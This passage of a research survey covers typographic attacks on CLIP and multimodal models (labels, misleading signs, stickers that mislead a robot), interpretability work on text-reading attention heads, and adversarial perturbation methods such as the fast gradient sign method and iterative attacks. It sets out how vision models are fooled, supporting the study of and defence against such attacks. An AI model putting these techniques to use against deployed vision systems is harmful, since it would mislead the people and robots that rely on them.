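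Each model had two possible answers, the object and the word on the note. CLIP-family models chose between them by zero-shot classification. Multimodal models were asked what the image showed, with the two names as options (a) and (b).

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
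| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 99.40% | 84.68% | 87.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

The OpenAI model in the top row fell from 99.22% to 33.85% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. It chose the written word about two times out of three, so the word was influencing its answer. If the writing had only made the object harder to recognise, accuracy would plausibly have fallen no lower than 50%.

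Most models did better than this one. Across all 99 models of the CLIP family, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 points with typed ones. Accuracy fell more when the note took up more of the picture. Handwritten and typed words also tended to fool the models on the same photographs. Among the models that did well on blank notes, the two versions had the same outcome for about 85% of the photographs on average. This is useful for other researchers, who can add text by computer instead of using real sticky notes.

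Accuracy on pictures with handwritten notes varied widely with the training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same architecture, ViT-B-16, each trained on a different collection of captioned pictures from the internet, and their accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The model trained on one collection, CommonPool, scored 88.7%. A model trained on only the CommonPool pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the filter passes on CLIP's own weakness to words in pictures. Plausibly, CLIP gives a high rating to any picture with its caption written on it, so the filtered collection has a larger share of such pictures and the new model gets more practice at reading.

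Resisting a misleading label is not always a sign of better vision. Some of the resistant models may simply have been unable to read the label, like a child who cannot yet read the colour words. A model trained on the large version of the DataComp collection scored 80.1%, while one trained on the extra-large version scored only 68.4%. CLIP-type networks that cut a picture into smaller patches were also generally easier to mislead. Both results would make sense if more training and finer patches helped a model to read. The number of settings in a CLIP-type network had no noticeable relation to its accuracy.

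In multimodal models, the size of the language model did matter, though not consistently. On pictures with handwritten words, LLaVA got 58.43% right with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 84.85% with one of 34 billion. All the LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image network as the top row of the table, so the improvement must have come from the language model or from how its developers trained the combination. But LLaVA with 13 billion parameters did no better than with 7 billion, and Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion, scored only 71.01%. Swapping in an image network that resisted labels better when tested alone did not clearly help either, and in a preliminary experiment overall performance went down.

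The strongest models in the study lost little accuracy. GPT-4o made about 31 more mistakes on the 1,162 photographs when the notes had writing on them, and Claude Sonnet 4 made about 95 more. The test also did not let the multimodal models answer "a clock next to a note that says taxi", which would have been the best description.

### Newer multimodal models

By 2026, some small, cheap models did nearly perfectly on these photographs. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini, a model from 2025, scored 99.1% with handwritten words. Three open models from the same year, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 78.7% and 92.9%. These scores alone don't show that the problem is nearly solved.

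The same models did much worse when the text suited the picture. In a set called SceneTAP, where a language model plans misleading text that looks natural in the scene, GPT-4.1 mini scored 86.8% and the open models scored between 59.3% and 72.3%. In another set, where a multimodal model makes up the misleading text, GPT-4.1 mini scored 54.8% and the open models scored between 4.5% and 17.1%. The questions in that set may be harder, but the text accounts for much of the failure. When Lu and colleagues replaced the influential words in the pictures with irrelevant ones, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 17.1% to 63.7%.

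Lu and colleagues also tested whether the appearance of the added words or their meaning misleads models. On a sample of 600 pictures, two of the open models averaged 88.9% accuracy without the added text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing the font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the words, or replacing them with nonsense or a neutral term such as "object", raised it to 86.6%. The effect depends mostly on whether the text is relevant to the question. If someone asks what colour a cloth is, the name of a colour written in the picture can change the answer, while an unrelated word has little effect.

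In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on a task where reading signs normally helps. They asked 20 multimodal models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for the coordinates where a photograph was taken. For each of 5,111 scenes, the models saw the original and four edited versions: one with selected signs removed, one with signs that fitted the place, one with unrelated text, and one with the name of a place on another continent. The median error was 282 km on the original photographs and 1,347 km with the false place names. All of the models tested are older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

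That comparison overstates the harm done by the false signs, because the original photographs had true signs that helped the models. Li and colleagues score a guess as e^(−0.005d), where d is its distance in kilometres from the right place, so a perfect guess scores 100% and one that is 138 km off scores 50%. The 20 models averaged 47.1% on the originals, 37.7% without the signs and 29.9% with false ones. More than half of the drop therefore came from losing the true sign, and the rest from adding the false one. Every model scored higher with the original signs than without them, so Fort's result also holds for ordinary street scenes.

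The false names still drew some guesses toward the places they named. Where Li and colleagues could find the false place on a map, the share of guesses within 50 km of it ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model is unlikely to pick a spot on the wrong continent by chance. But the false sign moved the guess closer to the false place in only 44.5% to 60.6% of the scenes, depending on the model, and some very large shifts raised the average.

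Larger models were not always harder to mislead. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored higher than the 30-billion version on the original photographs (42.8% to 38.9%) but lower on the falsified ones (25.5% to 29.0%). This comparison is a useful check on the LLaVA result because the two models belong to one family and the larger one was better at the task. The prompt required all the models to reply with coordinates alone, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if they could first reason about a mismatch between the sign and the scenery.

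A model may be right to trust a sign. A street name is usually much better evidence of location than the shape of the roofs, although a sign reading "Holland" may be in Michigan rather than the Netherlands. A model that ignored all text would never be misled by a label, but it would also miss a "no left turn" sign. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with some questions that require reading the text in a scene and others that require ignoring it. Strong multimodal models did not manage to balance the two.

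### Robots that look for objects with CLIP

Some robots find objects with CLIP-type models, which let the owner ask for anything in ordinary words. Iranmanesh and Liu tested how a sticker could affect such a robot in a simulated house. The robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. The researchers placed a sticker with the object's name along the robot's path, on a surface the robot would come across before the object.

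The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 of them. In the other three, it took a knife standing in front of the sticker, because CLIP had processed the knife and the writing behind it as one picture. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker, apparently because it never got a clear enough view of the writing.

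The 67.8% figure is weak evidence about robots in general. The original robot software did not use CLIP and was not vulnerable to stickers. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP so that the robot would represent systems that do use it. They had already confirmed that stickers could mislead one such system, a navigation program called EmbCLIP. Even without stickers, the robot completed the whole task in only 10 of 1,199 trials and got as far as the final placement in another 49. Those 59 trials became the test set.

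A single mistake could have lasting effects because the robot accepted anything with a similarity of at least 0.28 as the object it was looking for and saved that judgement on its internal map. Sometimes it moved away for several seconds and then came back for the sticker, relying on the map without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest having the robot classify an object again just before picking it up. That might have prevented the mistake with the knives, if the new view left out the sticker. It probably would not have helped in most of the other 37 cases, because the robot would have been looking at the same word with the same model.

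## Whether a model misled by a label has failed to see the object

There are two possible explanations for why CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. The label may have caused CLIP to represent an iPod internally instead of a fruit. Or CLIP may have represented both the apple and the word "iPod", but answered wrongly because the answer format allows only one class name.

The first account was the popular one in 2021. Vice's *Ultra Sophisticated Computer Vision Defeated by Pen and Paper* said that CLIP "could never look past the label". *Multimodal Neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the research, described fooling the model into "absurd classifications".

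Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to this way of talking in his Alignment Newsletter. He pointed out that CLIP in effect had to complete the caption "an image of ..." with one name from ImageNet's list, which has no entry for "Granny Smith with a piece of paper on it". CLIP might "know" exactly what was in the picture and still answer "iPod". Shah thought the evidence was too weak to say that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod.

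"Know" and "see" are hard to define for a network, but part of the dispute is testable. Researchers can check whether the numbers CLIP computes from the labelled picture still distinguish an apple from a pear, and whether that difference can affect the answer. If the label has erased the difference, rewording the options cannot restore it.

Some early experiments suggested that written words and objects compete to determine a model's answer. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, put "bike" in small letters on a picture of a Model T Ford. CLIP became less confident in its answer but kept it, and only larger lettering ("mountain bike") changed its first choice. The words "meat loaf" on a crossword grid also had to be larger when other words filled the background. These are single pictures, and the same results could occur if larger labels gradually weakened the model's detection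 of the object. But they fit Iranmanesh and Liu's description, in which written and visual evidence compete for one similarity score.

The wording of the caption can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also works without one. According to the list of contributions in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Chelsea Voss also confirmed it on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers and use no captions. But a probe must still return a single class, so Shah's main point still holds.

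### Offering CLIP a better description

The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Shah that the problem had already been solved. He linked to demonstrations in which rewording the options, for instance to describe an apple with a label on it, had largely eliminated the errors. Shah accepted this and told his readers that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, ran a larger test on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with the name of a wrong class printed on it. They first had CLIP choose between two short captions, one naming the object and the other naming what the printed word referred to. They then added two longer captions, which for the apple would be "an image of a Granny Smith with a word iPod written on top of it" and "an image of an iPod with a word iPod written on top of it". Accuracy rose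 by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. They conclude that the image network extracts the information correctly and that the short captions caused the errors.

The description of an iPod with "iPod" written on it is a useful control. Without it, CLIP could have picked the right description just because it mentioned writing. But the apple is the only alternative to the iPod in the list, so a network that had detected the word "iPod" but no actual iPod could still have picked the right description by elimination. A stricter test would also offer descriptions of a pear and a tennis ball with the same label.

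The correct long description is also the only option that names both things. An embedding with some apple and some iPod in it might match that sentence best even if the embedding did not encode which was the fruit and which was the word. Adding the option "an image of an iPod with the word Granny Smith written on it" would test this, and CLIP might well do badly on it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines how CLIP matches pictures to texts as if the texts were unordered collections of words, which mixes up which property belongs to which object. Linear probes could recover the pairing from the picture's embedding alone and from the text's embedding alone, so the problem seems to lie in how the two are compared.

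Better wording doesn't reliably help either. In *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) collected photographs containing both a known object and known text, and checked which of the two correct answers CLIP chose. The choices split evenly overall, but for most individual photographs CLIP strongly favored one answer, often for no obvious reason. Menon and colleagues then added phrases to the options specifying either the object or the text. Choices of the text rose by 11% when they asked for text, but choices of the object fell by 9% when they asked for objects. CLIP's image network computes its embedding without access to the sentences, so no wording can change what the embedding contains.

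They had much more success by changing the picture. They trained one border of pixels to make CLIP favour objects and another to make it favour text, without changing CLIP itself. On new photographs, CLIP chose the object 97.7% of the time with the object border and the text 95.2% of the time with the text border. Each border is the same around every photograph, so it can't reveal what a particular photograph shows. This is good evidence that CLIP can encode an object when text is in view. It is weaker evidence about the embedding of the original photograph, because the border changes what the network computes.

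Cheng and colleagues also tested LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model from 2023 that uses CLIP's image network. Across questions about objects, colours, numbers and common sense, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.2% on pictures with misleading words. Telling it to describe the visual details before answering raised its accuracy on the misleading pictures to 74.0%, although the instruction didn't name anything in the pictures. CLIP's image network must therefore have passed on a good deal of information about the objects, which LLaVA had not been using.

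### Switching off the parts that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, for information about the object and the word. These networks keep a list of numbers for each patch of a picture and one extra list, the class token, for the whole picture. The class token gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the picture's embedding comes from its final value.

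Hufe and colleagues took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. They trained two linear probes at every layer, one to recover the object and one to recover the printed name. A probe computes wᵀh + b, where h is the class token's list of numbers and w and b are learned from examples. This is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, so a probe's success shows that the information is already present in a simple form.

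The probe for the printed name did badly in the early layers and improved abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer it was more than 99% accurate in all the networks, though it only had to tell apart 100 names in three fonts, which is easier than reading in general. The probe for the object improved gradually through the layers. The order inside the network is therefore closer to the reverse of "read first, look later", which is how Noever and Noever had summed up CLIP's behaviour.

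A probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For that, Hufe and colleagues turned to attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head gives every patch a weight and adds information from the patches to the class token in proportion to those weights. To find the heads that carry text, they printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's weight on the patches fell on the words. Most heads put no extra weight on the words. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the average, and the accuracy of the probe for the printed name began its steep rise only after those layers.

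One such head in the smallest network gave little attention to the patches when a picture contained no writing. Some of the supposedly text-free ImageNet pictures activated it anyway, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

Hufe and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. They left a head off if this improved accuracy on labelled training pictures. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had dropped by one percentage point, or when too many heads in a row had made no improvement. The table gives the results on test pictures. Its last column shows a rival defence, which detects words and blurs them before the picture reaches the network.

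| Network | Heads switched off | Clean pictures | Labelled pictures | Labelled, heads off | Labelled, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

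Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on labelled pictures by 17 to 22 points. On clean pictures from the same classes, no network lost as much as one point, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a benchmark of aircraft. Switching off the same heads also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of pictures with handwritten notes, which had not been used to choose the heads. In a CLIP-type network for diagnosing skin lesions, printed words had cut accuracy on one melanoma set from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%.

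This is evidence that a few heads caused the change in the answers, because only their contribution changed while the picture, the printed word and the answer options stayed the same. The words also misled the network more when Hufe and colleagues increased the weight these heads put on the patches, and less when they reduced it. The networks also became worse at reading, losing between 8 and 30 points on a test of word recognition. If the heads had been useful for vision in general, object recognition should have suffered too.

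The result is strong evidence against the idea that the label stops the network from seeing the object. Setting numbers in the network to zero can't add information about the apple, so if the network then gives the right answer, that information must have been available through its other parts while the label was in the picture. Blurring the text worked better as a defence, but it is weaker evidence on this question because it removes the word from the picture.

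By the table's figures, switching off heads restored only 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the labels. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from lettering that covered part of the object, since accuracy was still four to six points lower than without labels even when the text was blurred. A larger gap remained in ViT-G, so other parts of that network may also carry information about the text.

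The experiment could also have supplied the answer through its search for heads, which used the correct class names to decide which ones to leave off. Choosing 29 heads out of 288 is unlikely to teach a network what a shark looks like, but a search without class names would be a better test. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) describes one.

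Liu and colleagues' method treats the information a head takes from each patch as a point in a space, and picks many random directions in that space. Most of the directions mean nothing, but some happen to line up with the presence of writing. For each direction, the method computes A(V − F) at every patch, where A is the weight the head gives the patch, V is how far the patch's information points in that direction, and F is the same measure for the head's combined output. The value is high when the head gives a lot of weight to a patch whose information points further in that direction than the combined output does. If the high values cluster on the printed words, the head probably carries information about text. Liu and colleagues flag the heads that stand out from the rest of their layer and stop the class token from taking any information from the patches through those heads.

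The search used the locations of the words in 1,280 pictures and took less than a minute per network. On 1,000 pictures with handwritten notes, ViT-H's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the share of answers that followed the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. Averaged over five networks and four sets of pictures, accuracy was about six points higher than with the Dyslexify method on the same amount of data, and accuracy on clean pictures was nearly the same (81.0% against 81.3%). Because the search used no information about what the pictures show, the knowledge of the objects must have come from the network.

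None of this carries over easily to multimodal models. When Liu and colleagues switched off text heads in the image networks of seven such models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, accuracy on misleading pictures improved by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. Hufe and colleagues had expected such a difficulty because their method protects the class token, while many multimodal models pass the patches to the language model, so the words can still reach it. When a multimodal model follows a label, the conflict between word and object may be resolved largely in the language model.

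### Giving the image network the question

CLIP computes one embedding per picture, regardless of what question is later asked about it. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) at Google modified SigLIP, a network of the CLIP family, so that its image network takes an instruction along with the picture and computes a different embedding for each instruction. They trained it on about 16.4 million combinations of a picture, a question and an answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had written for ImageNet pictures.

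One of their examples is an apple labelled "iPod". The network's attention concentrates on the label when the instruction is to find the text, and on the apple when the instruction is to identify the fruit. This is an attention map for a single picture, so it doesn't measure how often the network succeeds. The broader results come from GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects in photographs and how they relate. A small SigLIP network picked the right answer 12.0% of the time. Adding the question to each candidate answer raised this only to 13.0%, which agrees with what Menon and colleagues found about wording. The retrained network, which received the question together with the picture, reached 71.2%.

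Retraining can create an ability, so these figures are weak evidence of what the original network had already detected. They do support Shah's diagnosis that the task is ambiguous. When an apple has a label on it, "What is this?" has two reasonable answers, and a network that is never given the question has no way to choose between them.

Under the rule from an earlier section, anyone who claims a hidden competence must remove the obstacle without altering the system or supplying the answer. Switching off heads doesn't supply the answer, but it alters the system. The learned border comes closer to meeting the rule because it leaves the network's settings unchanged and is the same for every photograph, though Menon and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs, not deliberate attacks. Together, these results make a good case that CLIP can recognise an object with a label on it. But when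 the user wants the object identified, CLIP must also give it priority over the label, and the results don't show that it can.

### How far the Stroop effect is a fair comparison

When people in the Stroop task say the written word instead of the ink colour, their mistake doesn't show that they can't see colours. The same reasoning applies to CLIP, since it can usually name colours when no colour word interferes.

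Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, showed CLIP coloured shapes on coloured backgrounds and asked for the shape's colour. CLIP was right 83% of the time when neither colour was black, white or grey. When shown colour words written in a different colour on a white background, it chose the ink colour for 16.7% of the images, close to what Teker and colleagues found. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the ink colour for only about 2% of the images, the colour named by the word for 60% and the background colour for 38%. Arias and colleagues tried five phrasings on those images, including "The word is written in ___ font", and none did better.

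But the comparison with people is flawed in several ways. CLIP's image network receives no instruction, while people hear one before they look and can keep it in mind despite the distracting word. That is why the conflict slows people down more than it reduces their accuracy.

A person who slips can also correct the mistake and report that the word was "red" and the ink was green. CLIP can only score sentences that someone else has written. Given its trouble with word order, it might not reliably score "the word red in green ink" above "the word green in red ink".

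## Adversarial perturbations

The label on the apple misleads CLIP, but a person can see the label and guess what went wrong. Other changes to an image can switch a network's answer without being visible to people. In the best-known example, from 2014, researchers at Google changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and an image classifier then identified the panda as a gibbon.

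### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) take this definition from Ian Goodfellow and others in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They warn that the definition does not require the change to the input to be invisible. If it did, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because a change that alters a person's answer has altered what the person sees. They also warn that "mistake" does not mean disagreement with people. For example, a network that tests whether numbers are prime should give the correct answer even if people in a hurry would give a different one.

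The correct label for an altered photograph is hard to establish. Once someone has changed the pixels, the picture no longer records a real scene, so what was in front of the camera can't determine the label. Elsayed and colleagues therefore count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph. They assume, sometimes wrongly, that the change is too small to alter the true class.

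The apple labelled "iPod" is also an adversarial example by this definition. Fort would not count stickers as traditional adversarial attacks, and most research concerns a narrower category, adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes usually spread over the whole picture.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first adversarially perturbed photographs. They started with a picture that AlexNet classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and had a computer search for the smallest change that would make AlexNet choose that class. They selected their example photographs at random, and AlexNet classified every altered version as an ostrich. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In all the networks they studied,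 they found a close adversarial version of every picture they tried.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a computer to evolve or adjust patterns, without starting from a photograph, until a network gave a high probability to a chosen class. The resulting images mean nothing to people, yet networks classified them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. One network labeled white noise a lion with certainty.

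These "fooling images" test something different from perturbed photographs. The panda photograph has a correct label, which the network misses, but white noise belongs to none of the available classes. An ordinary classifier has to name one anyway, so its real fault is doing so with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that such errors can be produced with hardly any searching. They fed 1,000 images of random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and for 93.4% of them it gave some class a probability above 50%. About half of those answers were "frog". This is a good reason to distrust the network's confidence on strange inputs, but it is poor evidence about whether the network can recognise an actual frog.

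### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained perturbations with a simple sum. Suppose that a score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, with some weights positive and others negative. The attacker may change each input by 1/255, one brightness step. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, each change adds 0.01/255 to the score, and together they add

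150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

After the softmax step, an extra 5.9 for one class multiplies its odds against any other by about 365, which is enough to overturn a confident answer. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, every pixel value still changes by the same amount, but the effects on the score mostly cancel out. The typical total is then √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which would have no noticeable effect.

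In general, a change η to the input x turns the score w·x into w·x + w·η, where w is the list of weights. If no input may change by more than ε, the best choice is η = ε sign(w), and the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same as pictures get bigger, but the effect on the score grows with n. For a picture of 784 pixels, the size used in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the same weights and the same change of 1/255 would add only 0.03. This fits the observation, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, take from earlier work, that ImageNet pictures are easier to attack than MNIST or CIFAR pictures. (ImageNet also has many more classes, which may help the attacker.)

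A deep network is not a weighted sum, but its designers build it largely from parts that behave like one, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as if it were linear close to a given picture. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, how fast the network's error rises as that value rises. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error:

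η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the network's settings and y is the correct label. On MNIST, each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see changes of this size but can still read the digits easily. A network that normally got about 1% of the digits wrong got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

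The linear account also explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. If the networks have learned similar weights, a change aligned with one set of weights will be roughly aligned with the other. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations transferred even between networks trained on different pictures. The rates varied widely. Between two small digit networks, 6.6% of the altered digits caused errors when transferred in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear explanation by giving a simple linear classifier digits that had been perturbed to fool a deep network. When the classifier and the network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

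Later measurements count against the original explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each. If the explanation were right, a picture and its perturbed version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the boundaries between regions exactly and found that the two pictures lie in different regions. It also found more boundaries in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

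Su and colleagues found similar evidence in 18 ImageNet classifiers. When they used the fast gradient sign method to push pictures towards a particular wrong class, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, and larger steps lowered the success rate. Ten smaller steps, with a new gradient at each, worked well on all the networks. If the networks had been close to linear, one step should have done nearly as well as ten. So the sum explains how thousands of tiny changes can have a large joint effect, but not why training produces networks whose output changes so steeply in some directions. Another proposal is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the class but that tiny changes can erase.

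### Searching for the worst change

The fast gradient sign method is a quick, approximate answer to a general problem: among all the changes δ that stay within the perturbation budget ε, find the one that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The loss L is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. The usual limit on the perturbation for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each red, green or blue value can change by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range.

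Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers search for an approximate solution. They start from a random change within the budget and compute the gradient of the loss. They move every pixel value a small step, perhaps 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any change that exceeds the budget. Then they recompute the gradient for the new picture and repeat. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.

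Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because an untried attack could lower it.

The budget is also a crude measure of how similar two pictures look. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that turning a picture by a degree or two changes many pixel values by a lot, although people hardly notice. People can, however, notice a change to just a few pixels on an important edge. A robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 therefore doesn't measure how well a network handles tilted or blurred pictures.

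### Training on attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks on itself. Formally, it looks for the settings θ that minimise

the average over training pictures of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum taken over every δ within the budget.

For each batch of pictures, the computer first attacks the current network to find harmful changes to the pictures. It then adjusts the network to classify the altered pictures correctly, and attacks the adjusted network on the next batch. With the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

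Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on MNIST, using a single attack step and giving equal weight to clean and altered digits. The network's error on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81.4%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of the same size, and its error on attacked digits stayed between 86% and 91%. This is expected, because random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, so training on them does little to prepare the network for aligned changes.

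But the 17.9% comes from the same one-step attack that the researchers used in training. Weak tests like this made many early defences look better than they were. Some defences also made the attacker's search fail without removing the harmful changes. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. The output then changes in jumps, and the slope between jumps is zero. An attacker who follows the slope has no direction to go in, so the defence appears to work. But the harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can often find them by computing the perturbation on a similar network without the rounding.

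Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, describes this problem in a defence he designed. The defence adds a step that picks the most probable class and uses it to adjust the final comparison, so a small change to the picture can abruptly change the network's internal state. Ordinary gradient attacks would miss many harmful changes and create a "false sense of security". Wang therefore also attacks several substitute models, including the plain classifier inside the defence, and keeps the altered pictures that fool the whole system.

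Other defences tried to detect altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Su and colleagues report that a single attack method got past ten such detectors. Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. Its developers retested published defences with it and found that robust accuracy was lower than first reported in almost every case.

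### How robust the best classifiers are

By 2024 the best networks classified nearly all of CIFAR-10's clean test pictures correctly, but the record for robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 71%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether bigger networks and more training pictures would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on computer-generated pictures of varying number and quality, and fitted a curve to the results. Their best network, trained on 300 million such pictures, reached 74% robust accuracy.

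The curve levels off near 90%, however much computing power is added. Getting close to that ceiling would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top AI chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks trained in the study and assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better method could require much less computation.

They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people, too, would give the original label to only about 90% of all attacked pictures, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. In one case, people shown an altered photograph of a horse no longer called it a horse. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so slightly changing the brightness in the right places can change how part of an animal looks.

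The network failed on 26% of the attacked pictures. Unsuitable labels could account for up to 10 of those percentage points, so at most about 38% of its failures were answers that many people would have accepted. The fair comparison for the network's 74% accuracy is therefore the human score of about 90%, rather than 100%.

The record has barely moved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classified 93.6% of the clean pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. No CIFAR-10 model on the list was newer than 2024. The table gives averages over the leaderboard's models, and its last column compares each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design. CIFAR-100 has pictures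 of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14 points, while the losses on the other two datasets hardly change. Making a model robust still nearly always lowers its accuracy on clean pictures. Only two of the 186 robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

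Among networks without any defence, those with higher benchmark scores tended to be fooled by smaller changes to an image. Su and colleagues found this by comparing 18 ImageNet classifiers, which ranged from a small MobileNet with 41.5% top-1 accuracy to NASNet with 82.7%, both from 2017. A network's design affected how easily it could be fooled more than its size did.

Higher robust accuracy doesn't have to come from better recognition either. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a standard CLIP network, starting from the input, with parts from an adversarially trained one. At a budget of 4/255, the standard network got none of the attacked pictures in one benchmark right. Replacing its first layer, which turns patches of the picture into numbers, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%,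 close to the best that any further replacement achieved.

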